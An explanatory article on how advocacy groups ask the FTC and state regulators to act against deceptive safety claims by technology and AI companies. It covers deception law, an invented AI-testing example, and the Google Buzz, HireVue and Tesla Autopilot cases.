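# Advocacy group complaints to regulators over deceptive AI safety practices

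## How a complaint to a consumer protection regulator works

AI companies make public statements about safety, such as policies on how they test new models, descriptions of chatbots as suitable for particular users, and commitments to put safeguards in place before a product goes on sale. Advocacy groups in the United States that believe such a statement is false, or such a commitment has been broken, have asked consumer protection regulators to act by filing a complaint, also known as a request for investigation. The complaint sets out what the company said, what it did instead and which law the group believes it broke. Filing one does not start a lawsuit, and the regulator has no duty to act on it.

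Many of these complaints go to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. The FTC relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Section 5 sets no safety standard for AI, but it lets the FTC act when a company's conduct doesn't match its claims. A company that promises careful testing and then skips it is therefore more exposed to enforcement than one that never promised any. Other complaints go to state attorneys general, who enforce their states' consumer protection laws.

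### From filing to outcome

The FTC's *Nonadjudicative Procedures* (2023), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, require only a signed statement that describes the alleged violation, names the company and includes whatever evidence the writer has. Advocacy groups write far more than that. In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a nonprofit in Washington, asked the FTC to stop OpenAI from releasing new commercial versions of its GPT models. CAIDP's complaint, *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), ran to 46 pages and looked like a court pleading, with a caption, sections on the parties and on jurisdiction, and numbered allegations. But under the FTC's rules, a person who complains does not become a party to any proceeding that follows, so the group cannot demand documents from the company, question its staff or appeal against the outcome.

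After filing, the group often hears nothing. Seven weeks after CAIDP filed, one of its fellows, Christabel Randolph, used a public FTC meeting to ask the commissioners whether they had opened an investigation. The FTC had not acknowledged the complaint, according to *In the Matter of OPEN AI* (2023), CAIDP's running account of the case. Such silence is hard to interpret because it can mean that nobody at the agency took up the complaint or that staff are already investigating in private.

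Senior FTC staff can open an investigation without a vote of the commissioners, and a complaint is one of several things that may prompt them to do so. The FTC Practice and Procedure Manual's *Procedural Issues in Investigations, Enforcement Actions, and Other Commission Activities* also lists requests from Congress or the President, referrals by courts, press reports and complaints from competitors. An investigation that follows a complaint may therefore have had a different cause.

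Staff may begin with an informal letter asking the company for information. To compel an answer, they use a civil investigative demand, the only compulsory tool the rules allow in investigations of deceptive practices. Once the Commission has passed a resolution authorising such demands, any one commissioner can sign one. A demand can require documents, physical objects, written answers and sworn testimony. The company must meet FTC staff within 14 days to discuss it, and normally has 20 days to petition the Commission to narrow or cancel it. The Commission rules on that petition within 40 days. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

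The FTC uses a civil investigative demand to obtain evidence, and issuing one does not mean it has found that anyone broke the law. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act separately lets the agency order companies to answer questions for a general study. In its overview of its authority, the FTC (2025) says these studies have no specific law enforcement purpose, so a company that receives a 6(b) order is not necessarily under suspicion.

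Investigations are confidential by default. In a policy statement on the evidence behind advertising claims, the FTC (1984) gave the practical reason that such cases depend on what the advertiser has in its own files, so the public has little to add. Confidentiality is also fairer, since publicity would hurt a company that may turn out to have done nothing wrong. However, the FTC can confirm an investigation if the company has already disclosed it in a press release or a filing with another government body, or if the Commission decides that the public interest calls for it. Petitions to cancel a demand also go on the public record, so a company that formally fights a demand reveals the investigation. Otherwise, outsiders depend largely on leaks to learn about investigations.

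FTC staff close an investigation when they conclude that corrective action is unnecessary or not in the public interest, and they may reopen it at any time. Some investigations may stop without being formally closed. If a company that received a demand hears nothing in writing from FTC staff for twelve months, it may stop preserving documents for that demand, even though nobody has told it that the investigation is over. The rules encourage a "speedy" resolution but set no deadline.

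If staff believe the company broke the law, the company may agree to a consent order, a settlement that binds it to stated duties without any admission of liability. The FTC publishes the proposed order for 30 days of public comment before making it final, and this is the only formal chance for an outside group to speak during the process. If the company will not settle, it may face a lawsuit if the commissioners have "reason to believe" that it violated the law. The FTC can bring the case before its own administrative law judge, whose decision can be appealed to the commissioners and then to a federal appeals court, or it can seek an injunction directly in federal district court. The FTC also calls its own charging document a complaint, so "FTC complaint" in a headline can mean either charges by the agency or a letter sent to it.

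### What makes a statement deceptive

Section 5 does not define "deceptive". The working definition comes from a letter that the FTC sent to Congress in October 1983, with two of its commissioners dissenting. In this Policy Statement on Deception, the FTC (1983) drew three elements from decades of cases:

- a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead
- a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances
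- materiality, meaning that the claim is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does

The FTC doesn't have to show that a statement actually deceived anyone, only that it was "likely to mislead". The wording of an express claim establishes its meaning. For an implied claim, the agency looks at the whole advertisement or document and may need surveys or expert testimony to establish how people understood it. An omission also counts as misleading when it makes the rest of the statement a half-truth. The FTC's list of established deceptive practices includes "failure to perform promised services", which is probably the closest of them to a broken safety commitment.

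The FTC judges a claim by how a reasonable consumer would understand it, which protects companies from eccentric readings. It quoted an older decision that the label "Danish pastry" is not deceptive even though a few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. However, a claim can be deceptive without misleading most consumers, as long as it misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers". When a company addresses a particular audience, the FTC takes into account what that audience knows, so it assumes more expertise for an advertisement aimed at doctors than for one aimed at children.

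Regulators generally don't challenge obvious exaggeration, which lawyers call puffery, or honest opinions if consumers understand their source and limits. But the FTC refused to accept "electronic miracle" as puffery when a seller used it to describe a television antenna. A slogan like "AI you can trust" would probably count as puffery, while a statement that a named test took place before a named release would not.

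The FTC presumes that express claims are material, because a company would be unlikely to make them if it thought customers did not care. It also presumes that claims are material if they significantly involve health or safety. These presumptions favour the complainant, but the company can offer evidence to rebut them.

The 1984 policy statement adds the "reasonable basis" requirement, under which anyone who makes an objective claim about a product must already have reasonable support for it. This is because an objective claim implies that the advertiser has grounds for it, and consumers would rely on it less if they knew there were none. An advertiser that states how much support it has, as in "tests prove", must have at least that much. If the advertiser doesn't state a level of support, the FTC decides what is reasonable by weighing factors such as the harm a false claim would do, the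 cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field would expect.

The rule matters greatly for safety claims because the FTC can win without proving the claim false. It need only show that the company lacked adequate support when it made the claim. Evidence the company gathers later does not remove the violation, though the FTC may drop a case if that evidence shows the claim was true.

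### An invented example

Suppose an AI company states on its website that "we test every model for dangerous abilities before release". An advocacy group could argue that this is deceptive because it is false. Since the claim covers every model, a single model released without testing would make it false.

Finding that model from the outside is harder. A missing test report would be weak evidence, because the company promised to test its models, not to publish the results. Stronger evidence would be an employee's account, an admission by the company or a report whose dates show that the tests ended after the launch. The company would then dispute the wording of its promise, and might say that an update to an existing system is not a new model, that a limited preview is not a release, or that a short automated check is a test. The group would have to show, perhaps with a survey, that a significant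 minority of reasonable readers understood the promise more strictly.

The group could argue instead that the company had no reasonable basis for the sentence. Readers may well take it to mean that the tests were good enough to find dangerous abilities, and a company needs support for reasonable implied claims as well as for express ones. The dispute would then be about what experts consider adequate, and expert opinion is far less settled on testing AI models than on testing tyres. Tests run after release would not support the claim, since the company said "before release". The company holds the records that would settle the dispute, and the FTC can compel it to hand them over but the group cannot. The group's realistic aim is therefore to raise enough doubt for FTC staff to ask for them.

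Materiality looks easier to establish, because the sentence is an express claim about safety. The company could still dispute it with evidence that customers choose a chatbot on price and quality and never read its testing policy. It could also raise a free speech defence, arguing that a document on AI risk written for researchers and officials is not advertising. The FTC (2016) has confined one of its policies on deception to commercial speech that it has authority to regulate. A group that cannot find a false statement can still allege unfairness, but it must point to substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

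Overall, then, the group's position on the law would be fairly good. Its problem is proof.

### Why the FTC can decline, and why first violations rarely bring fines

No group can make the FTC take up a complaint, even a strong one. Section 5 gives private parties no right to sue, so only the FTC can enforce it, and courts usually won't order an agency to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners wanted the Food and Drug Administration to act against the drugs that states used for executions. The Supreme Court held that the decision not to enforce is generally the agency's alone. The same discretion applies to orders already in force. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, sued to make the FTC enforce one and lost.

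The usual justification for not pursuing every complaint is that an agency has limited staff. Orrick's *FTC testifies before Congress on fraud prevention and consumer protection* (2026) reports that the FTC told Congress consumers had submitted 3 million fraud reports, with $15.9 billion in losses, and that it had brought 40 law enforcement actions against fraudulent schemes in fiscal year 2025. The FTC's rules also bar it from acting on purely private disputes, but a safety claim made to millions of users should easily qualify as more than that.

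A company that loses usually pays no fine for a first violation of Section 5. The FTC first obtains an order, and can seek civil penalties if the company later violates it. A consent order is therefore valuable even without a fine, because it turns a general ban on deception into specific duties, and the company can be fined for violating any of them. The FTC also has trouble getting money back for consumers. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the agency cannot use its power to seek injunctions in federal court to recover money. It must generally win an administrative case first, and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

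The rule about first violations has exceptions. A company can face penalties at once for breaking certain statutes or for knowingly breaking an FTC trade regulation rule, which defines a particular practice as unfair or deceptive for everyone. The FTC can also seek penalties from a company that knew the agency had already condemned the same practice in a litigated case against someone else. To establish that knowledge, the FTC sends companies a notice in advance. Its *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* covers claims about a product's safety features that lack competent and reliable scientific evidence. In principle, an AI company that received this notice and then made an unsupported safety claim could owe a penalty for its first violation. The FTC would still have to persuade a court that the earlier decisions, which concerned other products, apply to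 a claim about an AI model.

### Consumer reports and rulemaking petitions

Ordinary customers complain to the FTC too, in very large numbers. Under the FTC's rules, a customer's phone call and a 46-page filing both count as a "complaint or request for Commission action", but in practice the agency uses them very differently.

Reports from consumers go into Consumer Sentinel, an FTC database open only to law enforcement. Private organisations such as the Better Business Bureau also contribute reports. The database took in 6.5 million reports in 2024, according to the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025). The FTC does not verify reports or intervene in individual disputes, and it deletes reports after five years. The FTC and other agencies search the database for patterns and possible targets.

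FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* draws on about 200 complaints about major AI companies, which a journalist obtained through a public records request. One customer had paid $100 a month for a version of Anthropic's Claude with higher usage limits and reported that sessions kept cutting out. Another reported that ChatGPT still produced a name and school after its user had deleted them from its memory. An FTC spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency does not respond to each complaint but uses them to direct its investigations, and would not say whether any of those investigations concerned AI. None of the nine excerpts in the article is about a broken promise to test a model, which is unsurprising because customers cannot see whether a company skipped a safety test. A group that follows AI companies closely can file a complaint about such a promise, giving FTC staff a named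 company, a legal theory and the evidence in one place, though the staff can still ignore it.

A complaint asks the FTC to act against a particular company over what it has already done, while a petition for rulemaking asks for a rule that would bind a whole industry in future. The FTC once posted both in a single public list, which included a complaint by the Center for Digital Democracy against Google and Microsoft and a request by Catholic Charities for action and industry guidance on immigration consultants. In 2011 the agency largely stopped publishing petitions. Rohit Chopra, a commissioner at the time of the 2021 reform, recalled that his colleagues' handling of one 2019 petition amounted to "pretending we never received it".

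The reform changed this for petitions only. When the FTC announced the vote, it acknowledged that it had not previously been obliged to respond to them. The FTC's *Procedures for Responding to Petitions for Rulemaking* (2021) requires petitioners to supply the substance of the proposed rule and a full factual and legal case for it, including any known facts that count against it. A petition that meets the requirements gets a docket number, a contact at the agency, a notice in the *Federal Register* and 30 days of public comment. The FTC must then tell the petitioner whether it will start work on a rule, but the procedure sets no deadline for that decision.

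So a petitioner is entitled to an answer, unlike a group that files a complaint. A successful petition could also achieve more, because even a first knowing violation of a trade regulation rule brings penalties. But rulemaking is slow. The FTC must have reason to believe that the practice is "prevalent" before it starts, and it has to offer informal hearings with limited cross-examination. The agency was still publishing petitions for comment in January 2026 (FTC, 2026), but the prospects for an AI rule looked poor that month. Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids’ Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* (2026) reported that Chris Mufarrige, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" among its planned rules.

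### What state attorneys general can add

Every state has a consumer protection law that covers advertising, according to FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Many of these laws give enforcers stronger powers than Section 5 does. California's attorney general, for example, can sue under the state's unfair competition law for up to $2,500 per violation, even without an earlier order against the company. The total could be very large for a claim that reached millions of customers. In the same case, the attorney general can also ask the court to return money to consumers.

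State attorneys general can enforce state laws that have no federal equivalent, such as California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They also oversee charities. The FTC's authority over corporations covers only those that operate for their own profit or that of their members, so enforcing a nonprofit's duty to its founding mission is largely up to the states. An attorney general, who is elected in most states, can also sue without the majority vote of commissioners that the FTC needs.

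State attorneys general can enforce only their own state's law, and an advocacy group cannot force them to act, just as it cannot force the FTC. The boundary between state and federal law is also in dispute, since the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement in July under which federal law would override some state rules on AI outputs. Still, if one office declines to act, another can, and the FTC may share confidential material with state enforcers. A group with evidence against an AI company therefore has good reason to send it to the FTC and several attorneys general at once.

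## Two earlier complaints: Google Buzz and HireVue

Privacy groups were filing complaints with the FTC long before anyone filed one over AI safety claims. One of them, EPIC, had done so since at least 2000, against companies including Microsoft and the data broker ChoicePoint. Its 2010 complaint against Google preceded a consent order and then a $22.5 million penalty. The FTC apparently never responded publicly to EPIC's 2019 complaint against HireVue, which sells AI hiring software, but the company dropped the facial analysis that EPIC objected to. Marc Rotenberg, who signed the Google complaint as EPIC's executive director, later founded CAIDP, the group that filed against OpenAI in 2023.

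### The Google Buzz complaint

Google launched Buzz, a social network built into Gmail, on 9 February 2010. In its general privacy policy at the time, Google said it would ask for consent before using personal information "in a manner different than the purpose for which it was collected". In a separate Gmail notice, it told users that it processed their messages and contact lists to provide Gmail.

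Buzz used those contact lists to pick out the people each user emailed and chatted with most, and made them that user's first connections. Once the user created a public profile, anyone could see this list of connections unless the user found the setting that hid it. EPIC's *Complaint, Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* collected accounts of the harm this could do. An anonymous blogger wrote that her third most frequent contact was her abusive ex-husband, and that Buzz had given him access to comments she had meant for her boyfriend. A Texas lawyer warned that the lists could expose confidential relationships.

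EPIC filed its complaint on 16 February, a week after the launch. By then Google had changed Buzz twice, and the service now suggested connections instead of creating them automatically. EPIC still wanted the FTC to require Google to make Buzz fully opt-in and stop using private address books to compile the lists.

EPIC's complaint made a strong case that Buzz harmed users but a weak one that Google had deceived them. It asserted that Buzz contradicted Google's privacy policy without quoting the policy. Within weeks, EPIC's *Supplemental Materials in Support of Pending Complaint and Request for Injunction* filled this gap by comparing Buzz with the exact wording of the Gmail notice. EPIC argued that "the service" in that notice meant Gmail, so Google broke its promise when it used contact lists for a separate social network. This gave the FTC a specific false statement to pursue, as well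 as an intrusive design. When the FTC later explained its settlement with Google, it quoted the same promise and said that Gmail users had been reading it since 2004.

The director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau replied in March that the complaint "raises interesting issues" about what consumers expect to happen to their data, according to EPIC (2010). This was a better response than many groups get, but it didn't guarantee action. In March 2009 the FTC had answered another EPIC complaint, about Google's cloud services, within a day and in similarly encouraging terms, but eleven months later it had announced no formal action.

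### The consent order

On 30 March 2011, about thirteen months after EPIC filed, the FTC announced charges against Google and a proposed settlement. It alleged that Google had used Gmail information for social networking without permission, contrary to its privacy policy, and had not adequately told users that their most frequent contacts would become public. It also alleged that the buttons Gmail users saw, "Sweet! Check out Buzz" and "Nah, go to my inbox", were misleading. EPIC had claimed that clicking either button turned Buzz on, while the FTC alleged only that some users who declined were still enrolled in certain features.

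FTC staff also charged Google with falsely claiming to follow the US-EU Safe Harbor framework, a set of privacy principles for companies that transferred personal data from Europe. EPIC had not raised this issue in its filings.

The FTC noted in one sentence of its announcement that EPIC had filed a complaint about Buzz shortly after the launch. It did not say that the complaint had prompted the investigation, which could also have been a response to the thousands of users who complained to Google or to the heavy press coverage. Still, EPIC filed early and identified a promise that the FTC later cited, so the complaint probably helped.

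Google paid no fine, but the FTC's order barred it from misrepresenting how it protected personal information and required it to get users' express consent before sharing their information with third parties in new ways. Google also had to run a comprehensive privacy programme, which the FTC had never before required of a company, and undergo independent audits every two years for 20 years. These requirements applied to Google's products generally, whereas EPIC had asked mainly for changes to Buzz.

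EPIC and others proposed further safeguards during the public comment period. The FTC adopted none of them, according to EPIC's *FTC Finalizes Google Buzz Settlement but Fails to Adopt Any Recommended Safeguards* (2011). The order became final on 13 October 2011, 20 months after the original complaint.

### Why the $22.5 million penalty needed the order

Google was soon accused of breaking the order with a different product. It had told users of Apple's Safari browser that they did not need to opt out of one of its tracking cookies, a small file that lets an advertising network follow someone's browsing. Google said Safari's default settings had effectively the same result as opting out.

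The FTC charged that Google nevertheless placed the cookie on Safari users' computers for several months in 2011 and 2012. Google allegedly exploited an exception in Safari's settings to place a temporary cookie from its DoubleClick advertising network, and that cookie allowed the tracking cookie through. According to Inside Privacy, the practice became public through a *Wall Street Journal* article in February 2012, not through a complaint about Buzz.

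Without the 2011 order, the Safari statement would have been a first violation, which rarely brings a fine. But the order barred Google from misrepresenting how much control users had over the collection of their information, so the FTC could charge Google with violating the order and seek a civil penalty for each violation. In 2011 the FTC put the maximum at $16,000 per violation.

The Justice Department filed the case for the FTC on 8 August 2012, along with a settlement in which Google agreed to pay $22.5 million and disable the cookies. The penalty was the largest the FTC had ever obtained for a violation of one of its orders, but it was only about 1,400 times the maximum for a single violation. The theoretical limit would have been far higher if every misled Safari user counted as a separate violation.

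Google denied liability as part of the settlement, which the commissioners approved four to one. J. Thomas Rosch dissented because he doubted that a settlement with such a denial was in the public interest.

EPIC's complaint contributed only indirectly to the penalty, which came two and a half years after EPIC filed. The complaint helped produce an order broad enough to cover a later statement about another product.

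### EPIC's lawsuit against the FTC

Six months before the penalty, EPIC had tried to force the FTC to enforce the same order over a different Google practice. On 24 January 2012, Google announced that from 1 March it would combine each user's data from across its services into a single profile. EPIC believed this would violate several parts of the order. It could not sue Google under the FTC Act, so on 8 February it sued the FTC, asking a federal court to make the agency start a penalty case against Google within five days.

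EPIC relied mainly on the wording of the Act, under which a company that violates an FTC order "shall forfeit and pay" a penalty. It argued that "shall" left the FTC no choice. In her *Memorandum Opinion* (2012) for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Judge Amy Berman Jackson agreed that the word creates a duty, but held that the duty falls on the company that broke the order, not on the FTC.

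EPIC also argued that its case fell outside *Heckler v. Chaney*, the Supreme Court decision that leaves enforcement choices to agencies. It said *Chaney* covers only an agency's decision about whether to start a case, and the FTC had already investigated Google and obtained an order. This was probably EPIC's most appealing argument, since an order that nobody enforces has little effect. But Jackson found nothing in the Supreme Court's reasoning that limited it to new cases. She also rejected EPIC's fallback argument that the order itself gave the court a standard to apply, because the order imposed duties on Google but none on the FTC.

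The suit also had practical problems. EPIC admitted that it had not first asked the FTC to act, and Google's new policy had not yet taken effect. As the FTC noted in its *Motion to Dismiss* (2012), the agency had to notify the Attorney General before filing the case EPIC wanted, and could sue for penalties in its own name only if the Attorney General did not sue within 45 days.

Jackson dismissed the suit on 24 February, and EPIC's appeal failed ten days later. Three D.C. Circuit judges found the merits "so clear as to warrant summary action" (*Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Federal Trade Commission*, 2012). Google's new policy had taken effect four days before the ruling.

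Neither court decided whether the policy violated the order. Jackson wrote that EPIC's concerns "may well be legitimate" and noted that the FTC was reviewing the matter. But the penalty that followed in August covered only the Safari statements.

### The HireVue complaint

HireVue, based in Utah, sells software that records job candidates answering set questions on video and assesses them for the employer. About 700 companies used it. In 2019 the software analysed candidates' faces as well as their words, and HireVue said facial expressions accounted for 10% to 30% of a score, according to EPIC's *In re HireVue*. The company claimed to measure traits such as "cognitive ability" and "emotional intelligence".

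EPIC filed a complaint against HireVue with the FTC on 6 November 2019. Its deception claim concerned a single denial, quoted in EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019): HireVue told candidates that it did not use facial recognition or track their features "for identity recognition purposes". EPIC argued that the FTC's definition of facial recognition technology includes software that reads expressions or emotions from a face, so HireVue was using it and had no reasonable basis for denying it.

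The last four words of HireVue's sentence were a problem for EPIC because they let the company say that it had only denied using faces to work out who people were. Two days earlier, HireVue had said much the same in a statement to WBUR's *New Technology Uses Artificial Intelligence To Screen Job Applicants* (2019), claiming that it had never used facial recognition "to identify candidates". EPIC's web page on the case quotes the denial without the qualifier, which makes the contradiction look clearer than it was.

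The FTC would have had to consider how a reasonable candidate understood the sentence. HireVue could point out that it openly advertised that it analyzed facial expressions. But many candidates would never have read marketing written for employers, and some could easily have concluded that the software ignored their faces. The claim was arguable, but weaker than the one against Google, whose promise to ask for consent had no comparable qualifier.

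HireVue's claims about measuring psychological traits may have been a better target, since the company needed a reasonable basis for those too. EPIC did attack these claims as unproven, but as part of its argument that HireVue's practices were unfair. It argued that secret algorithms invaded candidates' privacy and denied some of them jobs, and that candidates could neither opt out nor meaningfully challenge a score. It also alleged that HireVue fell short of the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which the United States had endorsed. EPIC called these principles "established public policies", which the FTC may consider when it decides whether a practice is unfair. This was an ambitious use of principles that were only a few months old. Challenging HireVue's evidence would have been simpler, because the unfairness argument required the FTC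 to weigh injuries against benefits.

The FTC does not appear to have responded publicly to the HireVue complaint. EPIC's page on HireVue lists no letter, charges or order from the agency, whereas EPIC's *In re Google Buzz* lists all three. The FTC may still have looked into HireVue confidentially.

### Why HireVue dropped facial analysis

HireVue announced on 12 January 2021 that it had stopped using facial analysis in new assessments. EPIC (2021) reported the news under a headline describing the company as "Facing FTC Complaint From EPIC". SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, dated the change to March 2020, four months after EPIC filed its complaint.

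The timing fits EPIC's account, but the company gave another reason. HireVue (2021) did not mention EPIC or the FTC. It said its research had found that language analysis software had improved so much that visual analysis no longer added significant value. Lindsey Zuloaga, its chief data scientist, said in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021) that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact.

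Those numbers seem to conflict with HireVue's earlier statement that facial expressions accounted for 10% to 30% of a score, but the two sets of figures may measure different things. Zuloaga told SHRM that people's words and faces usually align closely, so facial data could account for a sizable part of a score while adding little information beyond the words.

Kevin Parker, HireVue's chief executive, acknowledged that public outcry had influenced the decision. Facial analysis gave customers some value, he told Wired (*Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants*, 2021), "but it wasn't worth the concern". His statement is the best evidence that outside pressure mattered, because it came from the company and does not fit well with its official explanation.

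But Parker was talking about public concern in general, and EPIC was one critic among several. Journalists were questioning HireVue's face scanning before the complaint, and academics and lawmakers were worried about automated hiring too. The complaint gave reporters a formal accusation to cover, and The Washington Post's *Rights group files federal complaint against AI-hiring firm HireVue* (2019) covered it. The complaint probably added to the pressure on HireVue to drop a feature it could do without, but the evidence does not show that it was the main cause of the decision, or that HireVue would have kept facial analysis without it.

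EPIC also got much less than it had asked for. HireVue went on analysing candidates' speech, including their intonation, and maintained that it had done nothing illegal. Because there was no consent order, HireVue could have brought back facial analysis at any time, and a misleading statement about it would still have counted as a first violation.

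## Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving claims

The longest-running case about safety claims for an AI product began on 23 May 2018, when two nonprofits, the Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog, asked the FTC to investigate how Tesla marketed Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. A week later they made a similar request to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses companies to make and sell cars in the state. The FTC does not appear to have acted. The DMV ruled against Tesla, but not until December 2025.

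### The claims the groups attacked

*Consumer Groups Ask U.S. Agency To Probe Tesla 'Autopilot' Ads* (Shepardson and Sage, 2018) describes Autopilot as an enhanced form of cruise control that partially automated steering and braking. Autopilot was a Level 2 system on the driving automation scale published by SAE International, an engineering association, which means the driver had to watch the road at all times. At Level 3, the driver can stop watching but must be ready to take over. Other carmakers also sold Level 2 systems, mostly as "driver assistance", but according to the consumer groups, only Tesla marketed one as "self-driving".

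The groups opened their letter to the FTC by blaming Tesla's deception for two deaths and an injury, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported. They began their letter to the DMV, *Request for Investigation of Illegal, Misleading and Dangerous Statements in Marketing* (2018), with the same sentence, and went on to attack these claims:

- the headline "Full Self-Driving Hardware on All Cars" on Tesla's website
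- a video on the same page, which began by announcing that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons"
- Tesla's statement that the US government had found Autopilot "to reduce crash rates by as much as 40%"
- a remark by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that "the probability of an accident with Autopilot is just less"
- the name "Autopilot" itself

The 40% figure was probably the easiest of these to challenge under the FTC's rules, because it was an express safety claim that cited specific support. The data came from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which said in May 2018 that it had not assessed whether Autopilot worked. As the groups pointed out, the data showed fewer crashes among cars equipped with Autopilot than those without it. That does not show that turning on Autopilot makes a crash less likely.

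The name "Autopilot" was harder to attack because its claim is only implied. The groups argued that Americans who hear the word think of the systems that fly airliners, a comparison Musk had made in 2014. Tesla could have replied that airliners still need pilots, so the word fits a system that a human supervises. The groups answered that pilots train extensively before they use an autopilot with passengers on board, while anyone with a driving licence can use Tesla's.

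### The evidence on what drivers believed

In 2018 the groups relied mostly on crashes to show that drivers had misunderstood Autopilot. Joshua Brown died in Florida in 2016 when his Tesla hit a tractor-trailer. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Brown had his hands on the wheel for about 30 seconds of the 37.5 minutes that Autopilot was on, and that his use of the system showed "a lack of understanding of the system limitations". In Utah, a driver who hit a fire engine in May 2018 admitted she had been looking at her phone. The groups also cited owners' videos with "self-driving" in their titles, and *New York Times* and NPR headlines that used the same term.

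Most of this evidence shows that people relied on Autopilot too much, but not why. Someone who films himself driving hands-free may be showing off, and a driver may look at her phone because the system has worked well for months. Musk attributed the accidents to complacency, telling analysts that "we get used to it". A driver can become complacent while knowing exactly what the system can't do, but the groups treated his remark as an admission that owners did not understand Autopilot.

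The groups wrote to the FTC again on 25 July 2019, this time with better evidence. Their *Renewed Request for Investigation of Deceptive and Unfair Practices in Advertising* cited an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety survey of more than 2,000 drivers, in which 48% thought they could safely take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot". No more than 33% thought the same of any other Level 2 system in the survey.

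The FTC may want this kind of evidence for an implied claim, and 48% is far more than the "significant minority" of reasonable consumers that the agency requires. But up to a third of drivers made the same mistake about systems with other names, so Tesla's choice of name explains only part of the confusion. The survey compared reactions to names, so it is weak evidence about buyers who had also read Tesla's warnings.

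The 2019 letter also cited a third death, in Florida that March, and more statements by Musk. In a *60 Minutes* interview, Musk had turned on Autopilot, taken his hands off the wheel and said "No hands. No feet." The car's manual told owners to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. The groups acknowledged that Tesla's website carried a disclaimer that the features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous", but objected that it appeared in small type below much bolder claims.

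The FTC does not appear to have replied publicly to either letter, though it could have looked into Tesla confidentially.

### Why the groups also went to the DMV

The groups could point the DMV to a more specific rule than Section 5. Section 228.28 of California's autonomous vehicle regulations, new in 2018, barred manufacturers from describing a vehicle as autonomous unless it met the state's definition, which corresponded to SAE Level 3 or above. Nobody disputed that Autopilot fell short of this, so the groups had to show only that Tesla's marketing amounted to calling its cars autonomous.

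The DMV took no visible action in response. On the day the groups renewed their FTC complaint, they also sent a second letter to Steve Gordon, the DMV's incoming director, titled *Request for Investigation of Deceptive and Unfair Practices in Advertising and Marketing* (2019). They complained that both agencies had failed to act on the first requests and urged California to act "in the absence of FTC action". They also planned to approach the state's attorney general.

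### The DMV's case against Tesla

The DMV opened an investigation in May 2021. Fortune (2021) reported it on 18 May, thirteen days after a Tesla driver died in a crash in Fontana, California. The highway patrol first said that Autopilot had been on, then retracted the statement a day later.

The DMV filed its first accusations, the formal charges in a licensing case, in July 2022, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). The newspaper also reported another filing on 20 November 2023. The DMV gives only the November 2023 date in its own announcements, probably because the later filing replaced the earlier one.

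The charges concerned Tesla's two California licences, to manufacture cars and to sell them. The DMV objected to the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a statement that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". It argued that Tesla's cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles when these advertisements appeared and still could not. The DMV's public summary of the charges does not include the 40% crash statistic.

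California agencies often have to go before an administrative law judge before they can discipline a licence holder, as Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot* explained. The judge hears evidence from both sides in a process less formal than a trial. Tesla's hearing ran from 21 to 25 July 2025. The judge sent the California DMV a proposed decision against Tesla on 20 November, and the DMV adopted its findings on 16 December, according to the agency's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

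### Tesla's defences

Tesla's main defence was that it had told drivers the truth. When the groups first complained in 2018, the company said its customers had "a very clear understanding of what Autopilot is" and gave examples of its on-screen warnings, according to Jalopnik's *Consumer Group Says Tesla's Autopilot Is 'Deceptive,' Calls For Investigation*. In June 2024 it asked for the DMV's case to be dismissed on similar grounds. Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reported that Tesla's lawyers also said "capability" referred to what the cars would do after future software updates. Judge Juliet Cox refused to end the case before the DMV had presented its evidence.

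In the 2025 decision, the judge ruled against Tesla on this point, concluding that its choice of names "follows a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", Electrek (2026) reported. On this view, a company cannot rely on a disclaimer to correct a misleading name. The warnings also hurt Tesla because they confirmed that its cars could not drive themselves.

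Tesla also argued that the DMV had waited too long. It said the agency had known about the two names since Tesla began using them in 2014 and 2016, and that Tesla had relied on the DMV's "implicit approval". According to Tesla's filing, as quoted by Automotive News Europe, the DMV investigated the Autopilot brand in 2014 and again, along with other names, in 2017, without taking action. Tesla added that in 2016 the DMV had considered banning terms like "self-driving" in its regulations but decided against it.

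This was perhaps Tesla's most sympathetic argument, though the ruling still went against the company. A business that a regulator has examined twice without taking action has some reason to think its advertising is lawful. But agencies drop matters for many reasons, including lack of staff, and if inaction counted as approval, a slow regulator could make a misleading advertisement legal.

After the ruling, Tesla complained that "not one single customer came forward" in the case. In passages quoted in *Tesla engaged in deceptive marketing for Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, judge rules*, the judge had already written that the DMV's authority over vehicle advertising does not depend on evidence that an advertisement deceived or harmed anyone, and that the agency may "act affirmatively to prevent deceptive advertising". The FTC's "likely to mislead" standard works similarly.

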